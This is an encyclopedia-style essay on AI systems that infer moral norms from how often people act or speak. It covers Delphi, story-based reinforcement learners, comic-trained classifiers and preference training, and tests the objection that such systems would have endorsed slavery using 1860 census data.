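# Norms learned from typical behaviour and the practices later judged wrong

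## Judging what is acceptable by what is common

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn which conduct is acceptable from what people usually do or say. A designer gives the system a large body of stories, forum posts or recorded behaviour, and the system infers that people queue, knock before entering and pay for what they take. The result is a frequency-learned norm, a standard of acceptable conduct inferred from how often people act or speak in a certain way. With this approach, the designer doesn't have to write down every rule of ordinary manners. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) also defended it on principle in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, arguing that humanity has not agreed on the general principles of morality and that scientists alone should not choose them for everyone else.

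A system that judges what is acceptable by what is common can endorse practices later judged wrong. If engineers in Virginia in 1800 had trained such a system on the newspapers, sermons, court records and daily conduct around them, it could well have classed slavery as acceptable. A system trained in Alabama in 1950 could well have done the same for a bus company sending Black passengers to the back. Anyone who finds that disturbing has a reason to worry about the same method today, since a system trained on the conduct and writing of the 2020s would absorb whatever moral mistakes are common now.

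A practice later judged wrong is one that people widely accepted in its time and widely condemned afterwards, such as slavery or legal segregation. People can agree on which practices the term covers while disagreeing about what makes the later judgment correct. One person may hold that slavery was always wrong, by a standard that applies in every century, while another may hold that moral standards belong to societies and that the standard on slavery changed. The term also covers less serious practices, such as smoking in enclosed spaces, which Jiang and colleagues mention and which was once normal in much of the world.

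### What people do and what they approve of

In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, the social psychologists Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) separated two meanings of the word "norm". A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do, while an injunctive norm is what people in a group approve or disapprove of. Descriptive norms affect conduct by suggesting what works. If everyone leaves the station by the side door, for example, the main door is probably shut. Injunctive norms affect conduct through the prospect of sanctions, which are any reactions that punish or reward conduct, from a frown to a prison sentence. People easily confuse the two kinds of norm because most of what a group approves of is also what its members usually do.

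Speeding on American freeways is common, but people disapprove of it. For the *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index*, Zhang and Steinbach (2026) surveyed 2,699 licensed drivers in the summer of 2025. About 48% had driven 15 mph over the limit on a freeway at least once in the past 30 days, and 91% thought that other drivers in their neighbourhood drove too fast on freeways at least sometimes. Yet 83% believed that the people important to them would disapprove of driving 15 mph over. A system that only observed traffic would find nothing unusual in that speed and would miss the disapproval it could find by collecting opinions.

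Just under half of the drivers, less than a majority, reported going 15 mph over the limit, and only about 13% reported doing so "regularly" or "fairly often". How common the behaviour looks therefore depends on whether one counts the drivers who ever do it or the trips on which they do. The gap between conduct and approval also depends on the speed, which a learner would miss if it treated all speeding alike. Many drivers consider 10 mph over the limit acceptable, according to Insurance Journal's *Despite Risk, Speeding Becoming Normalized AAA Study Finds* (2026).

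Seeing what others do can influence people even where disapproval is strong. In one experiment, Cialdini and colleagues tucked handbills under the windscreen wipers of cars in a hospital parking garage and watched what 139 returning visitors did with them. They littered the floor with wrappers, cups and cigarette butts before some two-hour blocks and cleaned it before others. When the floor was littered, 41% of the visitors threw the handbill down, compared with 11% when it was clean. Only the visible traces of other people's behaviour had changed between blocks, not Americans' views on littering.

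Another useful term for systems that learn from stories is "script", which means the usual sequence of events in a familiar situation. In a restaurant, the customer comes in, sits down, orders, eats, pays and leaves. A script is a descriptive norm spread out in time, and only some of its steps are backed by an injunctive norm. A customer who leaves without paying breaks a rule, but one who skips dessert does not. The sequence alone does not show which steps are obligatory or which are unjust. A script drawn from an Alabama lunch counter in 1950 might have included the staff turning a Black customer away, recorded in the same form as a white customer paying.

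David Hume, in *An Observation which may be found of some importance*, a passage from his eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*, remarked that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. He is usually read as saying that facts about what people do never establish what they ought to do unless a further premise supplies the "ought". Millgram (1997) notes in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)* that scholars dispute this reading, but the point holds whether or not Hume meant exactly that.

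For a machine that learns by observation, the further premise would have to be roughly that machines ought to reflect the preferences and values people display. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) considered and rejected this premise in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*. It closes the logical gap, but people regularly behave in ways that nobody would want a machine to copy (most cheat a little), and some societies have practised and condoned slavery. Kim and colleagues extended the point to opinion. A widespread belief that a practice is ethical is also a fact about people and does not make the practice ethical.

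### The historical objection in four premises

In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) made the historical case against Delphi. Jiang and colleagues had trained Delphi on a large collection of crowdsourced moral judgments so that it would output a verdict on almost any situation a user typed in. Talat and colleagues argued that such a system implicitly equates the average view with the correct one, although Americans once widely accepted justifications of slavery. The objection applies well beyond Delphi and has four premises.

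1. The system treats what is typical as acceptable.
2. Slavery and legal discrimination would have registered as typical.
3. The system would therefore have endorsed them.
4. Their commonness was no good evidence that they were acceptable.

Here, a system endorses a practice if it outputs the verdict that the practice is acceptable, which it can do without holding any belief. If all four premises are true, the method would have failed on some of the gravest questions of its day, for a reason that isn't specific to 1800 or 1950. Talat and colleagues think later generations will probably view present judgments as people now view past ones. They quote John Stuart Mill's observation that a belief can seem plainly absurd to a later age even though, in its own age, only someone of extraordinary genius and courage could have escaped it. The system's designers would be badly placed to notice the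 fault, because an engineer who shared the common view of slavery would have seen no error in the system's verdict.

The premises are of different kinds, and a critic of the objection can attack them separately.

Premise 1 is a claim about how systems are designed, and it is false of some of them. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, built a program that learns norms from English sentences and records separately how often people do something and whether it is permissible. It treats "People never eat on the bus" as evidence about frequency and "you should not eat on the bus" as evidence about permissibility, so it can record cheating as both frequent and impermissible. Jiang and colleagues defended Delphi differently, writing that it models what people judge to be right and that describing a moral opinion is not the same as endorsing it.

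Neither defence answers the objection. If planters and their clergymen had taught Olson and Forbus's program in 1800, it would have recorded "a man may own slaves" as permissible. Keeping frequency separate from permissibility stops a system from inferring approval from conduct alone, but it does not help when the approval itself was mistaken. Premise 1 therefore has to cover typical opinion as well as typical behaviour, which makes it true of many more systems. The defence that Delphi only describes holds only as long as people use its output as a description. Once a robot or a chatbot acts on the verdict "it's okay", that verdict is being used as a standard of conduct. Jiang and colleagues themselves do not endorse using Delphi to guide human decisions.

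Premise 2, which is about the past and the records it left, depends on what "typical" means, though it sounds like the safest of the four premises. Some households owned slaves, while far more people lived beside slavery without protest. The result could differ depending on whether one counts conduct, opinions or printed pages, and on whether the count includes the enslaved.

Premise 3 follows from premises 1 and 2, so an objector needs no separate argument for it if both are true. It is still worth testing, because a real learning system takes in far more than one majority view per topic. It also encounters arguments against the common practice and general principles that conflict with it, and no one can be sure by reasoning alone which of these will shape its answer. Researchers can test this directly by training a language model only on old text and asking it about the practice.

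Premise 4 is a claim about evidence, though it is easy to mistake for the claim that slavery was wrong. Someone who defends learning norms from what is common can condemn slavery without reservation and still hold that commonness is a fair guide most of the time, with slavery as a serious exception. People in 1800 also commonly fed their children, kept their promises and buried their dead, and later generations have not condemned them for it. The objector has to show either that commonness is no evidence of what is acceptable, or, more modestly, that it is weak evidence in just those cases where a powerful group benefits from the practice and the people it harms have no say in what counts as normal.

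### Endorsing a wrong and freezing a norm

The historical objection often comes with a further claim, that systems of this kind would have slowed or stopped moral change. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) illustrates this claim by asking what would have happened if Archimedes had created a long-lasting artificial mind with a fixed version of the moral code of ancient Greece, a society that thought slavery acceptable. The harm in this example arises because the mind is long-lasting and its moral code is fixed. It would be the same whether Archimedes had the machine learn the code by counting what Greeks did or dictated the rules to it.

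The endorsement claim is about the verdict a system gives at one date, while the freezing claim is about the system's effect on everything that comes after. The freezing claim can be false even when the endorsement claim is true. If the owners of the Virginia system retrained it every ten years on new newspapers and recent conduct, it would endorse slavery in 1800, but its verdict would flip at some later date, as changing opinion changed the training data. The system would have been wrong for decades, and perhaps late in changing, but people would still have changed their minds first. If instead nobody retrained or consulted the system, it would go on endorsing slavery with almost no influence on later events.

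The freezing claim can also be true where the endorsement claim is false. Suppose American abolitionists had built their own moral code into a permanent machine in 1850 and put it in charge of the courts. The machine would have condemned slavery. But most of the abolitionists who wrote the code would have assumed that women should not vote, and a court system that could never revise that assumption would have been a serious obstacle to later reformers. So a designer can stop a system from approving of past wrongs and still leave it able to block future moral change.

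A norm freezes only if the system's verdict stays the same while opinion changes, people or institutions act on that verdict in important matters, and no one can correct or replace the system. Premises 1 to 4 do not imply any of these conditions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future that meets all three. In that future, systems with values from the 2020s dominate governance decisions, and by the time people recognise what those values left out, the systems are too entrenched to modify. This is an extreme case of value lock-in, in which a set of values persists because the processes that would have changed it no longer work.

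Slowing moral change takes less influence than stopping it, and the dispute over Delphi was partly about whether such a model has any influence on norms. Talat and colleagues argued that a model that generates moral judgments cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms. Jiang and colleagues replied that the World Values Survey has reported majority opinion on moral questions since 1981, and that the social scientists who run it would deny promoting the opinions they report. This shows that researchers need not intend any influence, but it does less to show that they have none. Nobody told the visitors in the hospital garage that littering was fine, yet the state of the floor still affected what they did. Jiang and colleagues also note that people are more likely to say an action should be avoided if they believe most others try to avoid it. A survey that reaches newspaper readers every few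 years may have a negligible effect on what people think is acceptable. A system that millions of people consult daily, and that gives verdicts rather than percentages, could have a larger effect, but its size would have to be measured.

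## How learning systems turn frequency into a standard of conduct

Premise 1 of the historical objection is that the system treats what is typical as acceptable. Whether a given system does this depends on what it counts (acts, stories, verdicts or words) and on how its designers turn the count into a standard.

### A fraction and a threshold

In the simplest version of the method, the system classes an action as acceptable in a situation if its estimated frequency there reaches a threshold the designer has picked. Let n(s) be the number of times the system has observed situation s, and n(a,s) the number of those times in which someone did action a. The estimated frequency of the action is n(a,s)/n(s).

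Suppose such a system has watched 1,000 people collect medicine at a pharmacy, with these invented counts:

| Action | Visits | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for the medicine | 990 | 99% |
| Waits in line | 940 | 94% |
| Greets the pharmacist | 620 | 62% |
| Asks about side effects | 140 | 14% |
| Pushes in front of others | 30 | 3% |
| Lets a visibly ill customer go first | 12 | 1.2% |
| Leaves without paying | 4 | 0.4% |

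With a threshold of 50%, paying, waiting and greeting pass, but asking about side effects fails, as does theft. If the threshold is lowered to 10%, asking about side effects passes too. But any threshold low enough to include the kindness to the ill customer also includes queue-jumping, because queue-jumping is more common in these counts.

Counting only the visits on which the behaviour was possible would help here. A customer can give up a place to someone ill only when someone ill is waiting behind. If that happened on 15 of the 1,000 visits, the rate is 12 out of 15, or 80%, which passes easily. But the designer then has to decide what counts as the same situation before counting anything, and narrowly defined situations leave few observations. The table also doesn't record how people reacted. The 30 customers who pushed in may have met with glares and complaints, but those sanctions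 don't affect the fraction.

The observations don't determine the threshold either. They show that 14% of customers ask about side effects, but not whether 14% is high enough. The designer supplies the "ought" by choosing the threshold. If the pharmacy were in Alabama in 1950, and the clerk served white customers first on 950 of 1,000 visits, the rule would class that practice as acceptable at any threshold up to 95%. Premise 1 applies fully to this rule.

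### Commissioning typical stories

Mark Riedl and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology spent much of the 2010s trying to use stories to teach machines how people behave. Counting events in published stories is a poor way to learn what is typical, because people seldom write down what everybody knows. Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, pointed out that a news report of a bank robbery describes what made that robbery different from others, so a program that read only the news would never learn what bank robberies have in common.

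In *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence*, Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues (2012) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, roughly 60 cents a story to write about everyday events. They collected 30 accounts of going to a fast-food restaurant and 68 of taking a date to the cinema. Workers had to describe one activity per sentence in simple language, such as "John stands in line". A program built a script from these accounts, and the method became the core of a system called Scheherazade.

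The program first groups sentences that describe the same step. It compares their grammar, the meanings of their words and their position in the story, since waiting in line for tickets is a different step from waiting in line for popcorn. A group becomes an event in the script only if it reaches a minimum size. The cinema stories included unusual social moments, such as a hug, that few workers mentioned, and the cautious grouping left out many sentences as outliers.

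The program then works out the order of events. For every pair of events, it counts the stories in which one comes before the other and applies a statistical test. If n stories contain both events and k of them put paying before sitting down, the confidence in that order is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n,i) for i from 1 to k, divided by 2ⁿ. Li and colleagues found that a threshold of about 0.7 worked well. With ten stories, an 8–2 split gives a confidence of 0.99 and a 6–4 split gives 0.83, while an even split gives 0.62, which is below the threshold. A modest majority of the workers is therefore enough to fix the order. A later step restores some rejected orderings if they make the script fit the stories better, but rare events drop out because too few stories include them to provide enough evidence.

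When 144 other workers checked pairs of events from the cinema script, they agreed with 70% of the orderings between neighbouring events, and with all of those on which the workers themselves were unanimous. The script was a reasonable record of what people expected. The method could not yet separate alternative ways of doing something, so the restaurant script mixed driving up to a window with sitting down inside. *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs*, from 2013, describes a method that produces a plot graph, a network of events with arrows for order, links between events that never occur in the same story, and sometimes marks for optional steps. Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl wrote that such a graph "defines the legal space" of an interactive story. By "legal" they meant only that the program may generate the sequence.

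### From script to reward

Quixote, the companion system, applies that sense of "legal" to conduct. In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), Riedl and Brent Harrison hypothesised that a machine able to understand stories could learn the tacit values of the culture that produced them. Quixote expands the plot graph into a tree of every story the graph permits. It then trains an agent by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by numerical rewards), rewarding each step that advances one of those stories.

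Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, tried this in Pharmacy World, a small simulated town with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent had to bring home strong drugs or, failing that, weak ones. An agent rewarded only for returning with strong drugs would tend to steal them, because theft takes the fewest actions. Harrison and Riedl instead gave 10 points for each new event in the story, weighted by the event's importance, which they defined as the percentage of stories containing it. An event found in 90% of stories would earn 9 points. The weight is again n(a,s)/n(s), counted over stories, but here it sets the size of a reward instead of being compared with a threshold.

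After 200,000 practice runs, the agent obtained a prescription, withdrew money, bought the strong drugs and went home. If neither the clinic nor the doctor gave it a prescription, it bought the weak drugs. Every state outside the story received a reward of −1, whether the agent had just stolen something or crossed an empty square. The agent therefore learned only that stealing meant missing rewarded steps, not that theft was prohibited.

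The Pharmacy World result is weaker evidence for learning from typical conduct than it looks, because Harrison and Riedl drew the plot graph by hand. The graph generated 213 stories, none of which contained a theft, because they had not included theft in it. The experiment shows that a graph of acceptable behaviour can steer an agent, but not that a crowd's stories would have produced that graph.

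*Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) used crowd-written stories in Robbery World, a simulated bank robbery with a robber named John, a teller named Sally and the police, who had 97 possible actions among them. When the only reward was for ending the scenario, the police arrived at once and arrested John before he had taken anything. When the reward was for John leaving with the money, he emptied the cash register and walked out without dealing with anyone. Neither sequence matched the crowd workers' stories, in which John always interacts with Sally or the police, so Quixote rewarded the characters for acting out a robbery the way people usually tell it.

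In Robbery World, the agent's "acceptable" behaviour is a robbery that follows the usual steps. Stories about going to a slave auction would have produced a script just as readily, with the inspection and the bidding in their usual order. The range of permitted behaviour also depended on how closely Quixote had to match sentences in the stories to actions in the simulation. Lowering the designers' similarity threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 raised the number of permitted plots from 3 to 2,936.

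### Average behaviour, heroes and villains

Riedl was open about relying on what is common. In Science Friday's *“Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong” Excerpt Transcript* (2016), he said that machine learning picks out the most prevalent signals in a body of stories, and that these tend to be the values a society cherishes. Asked about violent television, he answered that antihero stories are a small minority of everything a society has produced. In Vice's *If We Don’t Want AI to Be Evil*, he also opposed leaving those stories out. He argued that a curator who did so would be claiming to know better than all of society what is right, and that more stories make it easier to find "that average behavior".

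This policy adopts premise 1 deliberately. The serious argument for it is that whoever selects the stories gains power over the machine's values, and a broad sample gives less of that power to any one person. But the policy would also have forbidden an abolitionist engineer to remove proslavery novels from the training data. Designers also cannot really avoid selecting. The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno told Vice that people will make judgments at every point in developing such a system, and Scheherazade's builders did so when they chose the situations, supplied the cast of characters and asked for typical events.

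Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), a press release with the same title as the paper, described Quixote as learning to act like the protagonist of a story instead of the antagonist. Riedl told Science Friday that antagonists usually get their just deserts, so a machine should in theory be able to learn which behaviour ends badly. The working system, however, rewarded progress through a plot graph and did not label characters as good or bad, which is why it could train John to rob a bank. The Christian Science Monitor's *Worried about amoral robots?* raised the further difficulty that human heroes sometimes do the right thing by breaking the rules.

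The commissioned stories are better than a count of acts in one respect. Riedl observed on Science Friday that people asked for even a very simple story tend to tell the computer what *should* happen. Their characters stand in line and pay. In the invented pharmacy, 4 customers in 1,000 stole, but a worker writing about an ordinary visit would probably not mention theft at all. The stories therefore mix descriptive and injunctive norms, which filters out conduct the storytellers recognise as wrong but not practices they see nothing wrong with.

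*Story Shaping* (2023), a later paper in the same line of work, replaces the crowd with a single example story. It describes agents that extract knowledge about objects, places and actions from that story and earn rewards for behaving accordingly. Typical behaviour then matters only if the person who picks the story cares about it.

### Learning from labelled conduct

A designer who wants to keep a system from treating common misconduct as acceptable can give it labelled examples of good and bad behaviour. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) took such examples from *Goofus & Gallant*, a long-running American children's comic about two boys in everyday situations, in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus always misbehaves. They replaced the boys' names with pronouns in 1,387 sentences from the comic and labelled Gallant's actions normative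 and Goofus's non-normative. They then trained several classifiers on half of the sentences and tested them on the other half.

The best classifier, a version of the language model BERT, labelled 90.8% of the unseen sentences correctly, compared with 61.4% without training on the comic. Twenty people who did the same task agreed with the comic 81.8% of the time, so the classifier matched the comic's standard more closely than they did. That standard did not depend on how often people misbehaved. Goofus misbehaves in every strip, but repetition did not make his conduct the norm. Frazier and colleagues note that swapping the labels would produce a model with the opposite values from the same sentences.

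The researchers also tested the classifier on *Plotto*, a 1920s handbook for writers, after asking crowd workers to label its 1,462 plot events. The instructions again relied on typicality. They told workers to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising or unsurprising in its context, which is closer to a question about descriptive norms than about right and wrong. The team discarded any event on which more than one of five workers dissented, leaving 555. The classifier trained only on the comic matched 74.1% of the remaining labels, and this rose to 83.8% after some training on *Plotto*. Discarding disputed cases is a normal way to clean data, but it removes the conduct people disagree about, and moral change usually begins with such disagreement.

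Two of the researchers' choices about old material also bear on the historical objection. They used only *Goofus & Gallant* strips from 1995 to 2017, because social conventions in the comic had changed since its early years. Before collecting labels for *Plotto*, they removed overtly racist or misogynistic plot events, which helped bring the total down from 1,462 to 900. That removal depended on the judgment of people in 2019. Nothing in the learning method would have excluded those events, and a team working in the 1920s might not have noticed them.

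In a follow-up, *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) used the classifier to guide agents in three text-based worlds. The agents earned points for a task, and the classifier's rating of each available action made the agent more or less likely to take it. In one world, a superhero had to stop a bank robbery. An agent trained on task points alone favoured the shorter route, which involved beating an informant and shooting the robbers, whereas two of the three guided versions almost always chose the gentler route. In a simulated post office, agents lost points for helping customers, and the agent that helped most earned only about 40% of the best score observed.

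The classifier was less reliable than those results suggest. Crowd workers had written three descriptions of each action, and with one set the superhero agent went back to mixing gentle and violent acts. On average, the classifier leaned towards labelling "make fun of others" as normative and "go south" as non-normative. Al Nahian and colleagues describe their approach as a form of descriptive ethics, limited to the particular people who hold the norms. Harrison (2024) listed "black and white morality" as a problem with extracting morals from comics.

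Jiang and colleagues built Delphi on the same principle at a much larger scale. They further trained an existing language model on about 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, which they compiled from earlier datasets written and rated largely by crowd workers. Other people who checked its verdicts on new situations accepted more than 90% of them. Common misconduct such as speeding poses no special problem for this design, as long as most workers disapprove of it.

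Delphi does, however, count opinions. Suppose 60 of every 100 workers would call an action fine and 40 would call it wrong. A model that must give a single verdict makes the fewest errors by answering "fine" every time, so the view of the 40 never appears in its output. This is majority amplification, in which a model gives the most common view more often than it occurs in the data. The practice extends well beyond Delphi. Sorensen, in a dissertation on aligning AI with diverse values, writes that most earlier alignment work treated human preferences as monolithic, although they vary between people and even within one person.

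### What a language model counts

The systems described so far are largely out of use. People now encounter machine judgments of conduct mostly through general language models, which learn in stages, with frequency playing a different role in each.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Suppose a passage recurs in the data, followed by "acceptable" 70% of the time and "wrong" 30% of the time. If the model gives "acceptable" a probability of p, its average loss, the error that training reduces, is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p). This loss is lowest at p = 0.7, where it is 0.61. It rises to 0.69 at p = 0.5 and to 1.39 at p = 0.99. Training therefore penalises a model for overstating the majority view as well as for understating it. The result is frequency matching, in which the model gives each view as often as it occurs in the data.

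The model matches the frequency of words, which can differ greatly from the frequency of acts. People pay for medicine far more often than they steal it, but the thefts are more likely to be written about. The frequencies the model learns also depend on context. It may predict a defence of slavery after the opening of a planter's letter and a condemnation after the opening of an abolitionist pamphlet. Because the distribution of continuations changes with the opening, a model that has only been pretrained has no single verdict on slavery that one could compare with a threshold.

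A user or company can change the proportions again through the sampling "temperature", a setting used in generating text. Setting it to 0.5 squares and rescales the probabilities, which turns a 70–30 split into roughly 84–16. At zero, the model always gives the more common answer. The same trained model can therefore match frequencies or amplify the majority, depending on the temperature.

Later training then moves the model away from the text. Developers first train it on examples of good answers that they have chosen or written. They often follow this with training on ratings, in which people or other models compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind that raters prefer. To stop it from drifting too far, a common version of this method penalises departures from the model's earlier behaviour. In theory, the best solution to that problem gives an answer y the probability

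π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the answer's probability before this stage, r(y) is the reward it gets from the ratings, and β is the strength of the penalty.

The formula multiplies how common an answer was by a factor that rises with raters' approval. Suppose that before this stage a model defends some practice 70% of the time and condemns it 30% of the time, and that condemning it earns 2 more points of reward. With β = 1, condemnation rises from 30% to 76%. If it had started at 0.1%, the same reward would raise it only to about 0.7%. If raters were indifferent, both answers would earn the same reward and the split would stay at 70–30. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows why frequency in the text can keep influencing a model after its developers have started teaching it something else.

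The reward also reflects how often raters prefer one answer to another. Under the usual statistical model of comparisons, a difference of 2 points means that raters prefer one answer about 88% of the time. A 60–40 split among raters gives a difference of only about 0.4, but with a weak penalty of β = 0.1, that difference turns two initially equally likely answers into a 98–2 split. Training on ratings can therefore move a model away from the majority view in its text while making it follow the majority view of its raters more closely.

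A fully trained model's output can be strikingly uniform. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. They found that the 11,800 stories favoured stability over change, were homogeneous and contained cultural stereotypes. The model learned from largely Anglo-American texts, which could explain part of this. But it had been through every stage of training, so its stories alone can't show how much of the sameness came from the texts and how much from raters' preferences. The model is also well behind those now in use. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a language model simply reflects how often people tell each kind of story.

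### Where premise 1 holds

One can check whether premise 1 fits a system by imagining that people's conduct changes while their opinions stay the same, and then the reverse. If the system's verdict changes with conduct, it treats typical behaviour as acceptable. If the verdict changes with opinions, premise 1 holds only in the broader sense that includes typical opinion.

| System | What its verdict follows | Fit with premise 1 |
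|---|---|---|
| Frequency-and-threshold rule | How often people do something | Full |
| Scheherazade and Quixote with crowd stories | How often storytellers include a step | Full, within the chosen situation |
| Delphi | What most judges say | Partial: opinion only |
| *Goofus & Gallant* classifier | What the comic's writers approve of | None by design |
| *Story Shaping* | One chosen story | None by design |
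| Language model after pretraining only | How often texts say something in a given context | Partial |
| Language model after later training | Text, chosen examples and ratings | Partial, and adjustable by its developers |

"None by design" describes the method. In practice, a comic for children is likely to teach what most parents already think, and a designer who picks a single story may pick a conventional one. The system then still endorses what is typical, but it does so because of somebody's choice, and a different choice would have produced a different verdict. This matters for the historical objection because a person with unusual views could have built a system that applied them. A Quaker in Pennsylvania in 1790 could have written labelled examples that condemned slaveholding, and the *Goofus & Gallant* method would have learned from them without difficulty. The Quaker could not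 have done this with the counting rule.

Whether a language model adopts the views common in its training text depends mainly on its later training. A developer today can choose examples and raters that push the model away from those views. A developer in Virginia in 1800 with the same tools could have done so too, but would probably have hired literate, propertied white men as raters.

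## Whether slavery and legal discrimination would have registered as typical

Premise 2 of the historical objection is that slavery and legal discrimination would have registered as typical. A system could look for what is typical in people's acts, in their statements of approval, or in their sanctions. These signals usually match in ordinary life. For example, people pay for their shopping, say that one ought to pay, and call the police when someone doesn't. With slavery the signals differ, so the premise can be true of a system that uses one signal and false of a system that uses another, even if both are trained in the same town.

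Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, define terms that help separate acts from sanctions. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce mainly because others have done the same before, such as saying "hello" when they pick up the phone. A behaviour is a norm when people throughout a society conventionally approve of it or disapprove of the alternative. A norm may therefore be a rare behaviour, because only people's reactions to it have to be regular. Some conventions need no enforcement, such as manufacturers making nuts to fit existing bolts.

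### Counting slaveholders in 1860

The 1860 census, the last before abolition, counted 395,216 slaveholders, who held an average of ten people each (Hacker, Huynh and colleagues, 2024, *IPUMS Full Count Datasets of Slaves and Slaveholders in the United States*). The nearly four million people they held made up about 13% of the country's population.

How common slaveholding looks depends on the group one compares the slaveholders with. Dividing their number by all 27.2 million free people in the country gives 1.4%, the probable origin of a figure examined in Snopes' *Did Only 1.4 Percent of White Americans Own Slaves in 1860?* (2019). But that total includes infants, the wives and children of slaveholders, and everyone in states that had banned slavery. Other groups give very different results:

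| Group | Share who held slaves |
|---|---|
| Free people, whole country | 1.4% |
| Free people, slave states | about 5% |
| Families, whole country | 8% |
| Families, slave states | 26% |
| White men aged 50–74 in the South | 31.8% |
| Families in Mississippi | 49% |
| State legislators in Mississippi | 73.4% |

The family figures come from the state table in *1860 Census Population*, which divides the number of slaveholders by the number of families. This slightly overstates the share where two members of a family held slaves. Engerman, Sutch and Wright, in *Slavery*, estimate that 25% of southern families held slaves, down from 36% in 1830, while Hacker and colleagues put the share at about three in ten households. Part of the difference may come from which states count as southern, since the state table gives 26% for all fifteen slave states and 31% for the eleven that seceded. The figure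 for legislators is from Macmillan, a textbook publisher, which adapted it from the historian Ralph Wooster's study of southern officeholders between 1850 and 1860.

Under a rule that counts acts and applies a threshold of 50%, slaveholding would not count as typical among the families of any state, although Mississippi comes close. With a threshold of 25%, it would count as typical in the slave states but not in the country as a whole. Premise 2 is therefore false at any threshold that requires a majority, if it is read as a claim about how many free people held slaves.

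A census also records a single moment. Hacker and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of white southern males aged 15 to 19 held slaves, so many young men who owned nobody in 1860 could expect to become slaveholders later. Others used slave labour without owning anyone. *An Analysis of Slaveholders According to the 1850 Census* (Chiswick and Robinson, 2025) cites an estimate that owners were hiring out about 7.5% of the enslaved workforce at any one time. Price also limited who could own slaves, since a healthy young man sold for around $1,500 in New Orleans on the eve of the war. Counting only the families who could afford to buy someone would raise the share, just as counting only the pharmacy visits with an ill customer waiting raised the rate of kindness.

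The result is very different if the system counts what slaveholders did with the people they held. The census recorded only 3,018 people freed by their owners. Even if each had a different owner, more than 99% of slaveholders freed nobody in the period the census covered. A system that treated owning slaves as the situation and keeping them as the action would have found the action typical at almost any threshold. Laws caused some of this uniformity. Engerman and colleagues note that within five years of Nat Turner's slave rebellion in 1831, nearly every southern state prohibited owners from freeing slaves without the approval of a court or legislature. By the 1850s, Texas, Mississippi and Georgia had banned owners from freeing slaves at all.

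Slavery would have seemed even more typical in a system's training data if the data came from commercial records. Enslaved people accounted for 44% of all wealth in the cotton-growing states in 1859, more than any other kind of property. Deeds, loans, wills and insurance policies would have mentioned them constantly, even though most white families in those states owned no enslaved people.

### Who was punished

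Southern authorities did not punish people for holding slaves, nor did they punish white farmers for having none. Slaveholding was optional for free people, so it does not fit Leibo and colleagues' definition of a norm very well. The norms surrounding it required enslaved people to obey and stay, and everyone else to respect the owner's claim.

Those norms had heavy sanctions behind them. Last Best Hope of Earth's *The Fugitive Slave* recounts that the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 denied a jury trial to anyone accused of escaping and paid the commissioner who heard the case $10 for delivering the person to the claimant. The history *Fugitive Slaves (1619-1865)* covers the prosecution of people who worked for the Underground Railroad, the network that helped fugitives reach safety. Slaveholders filled most of the seats in most southern legislatures, which gives little reason to think their neighbours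 held the practice against them.

A system that learned from these sanctions would have classed slaveholding as permitted, and escaping or helping a fugitive as forbidden. This is worse than the conclusion that counting acts would support, because the system would also have condemned resistance to slavery. The result depends on an extra rule that whatever people do openly and without punishment is acceptable. Designers might well adopt that rule, since it permits wearing a yellow hat and thousands of other harmless things that few people do. But conduct can also go unpunished because the people who engage in it control the courts.

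The sanctions differed by region. From 1776 Quakers in Pennsylvania had to free their slaves or face expulsion from the Society of Friends. A system trained on the discipline of a Quaker meeting would have condemned slaveholding decades before the Civil War. Vermont prohibited slavery in its 1777 constitution, and New York completed its gradual emancipation in 1827. By 1860 a system trained on behaviour in either state would have found no lawful slaveholding.

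Northern sanctions were less clear about fugitives. Federal law punished people who helped them, while several northern states passed "personal liberty laws" to obstruct their capture. A family in Massachusetts that hid a fugitive could face federal prosecution and still have its neighbours' support. Leibo and colleagues describe a milder conflict, on a road where the posted limit is 65 mph but other drivers expect 75. A system that added up all the sanctions in Massachusetts would have learned a clear norm against owning slaves, but perhaps no clear norm about returning fugitives.

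### Who counts in public opinion

Nobody polled Americans on slavery in 1860, so a system that learned from statements of approval would have had to infer opinion from sermons, speeches, newspapers and letters. The result would have depended heavily on whose statements it included.

In the post *Anti-presentism = anti-wokeism ?* (John Q, 2023), the economist John Quiggin argues that slavery was never generally accepted in modern history. Enslaved people rebelled when they could, and Quiggin thinks that theologians such as Jonathan Edwards defended slavery only because other people condemned it. If so, a large body of proslavery writing is evidence that slavery was disputed, because people rarely publish defences of what nobody questions.

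This is a fair warning against treating the past as unanimous, but it doesn't refute premise 2, which requires a practice to be typical. A majority can approve of something that a vocal minority attacks. Quiggin's stronger point is that "generally accepted" usually means accepted by the people who held power.

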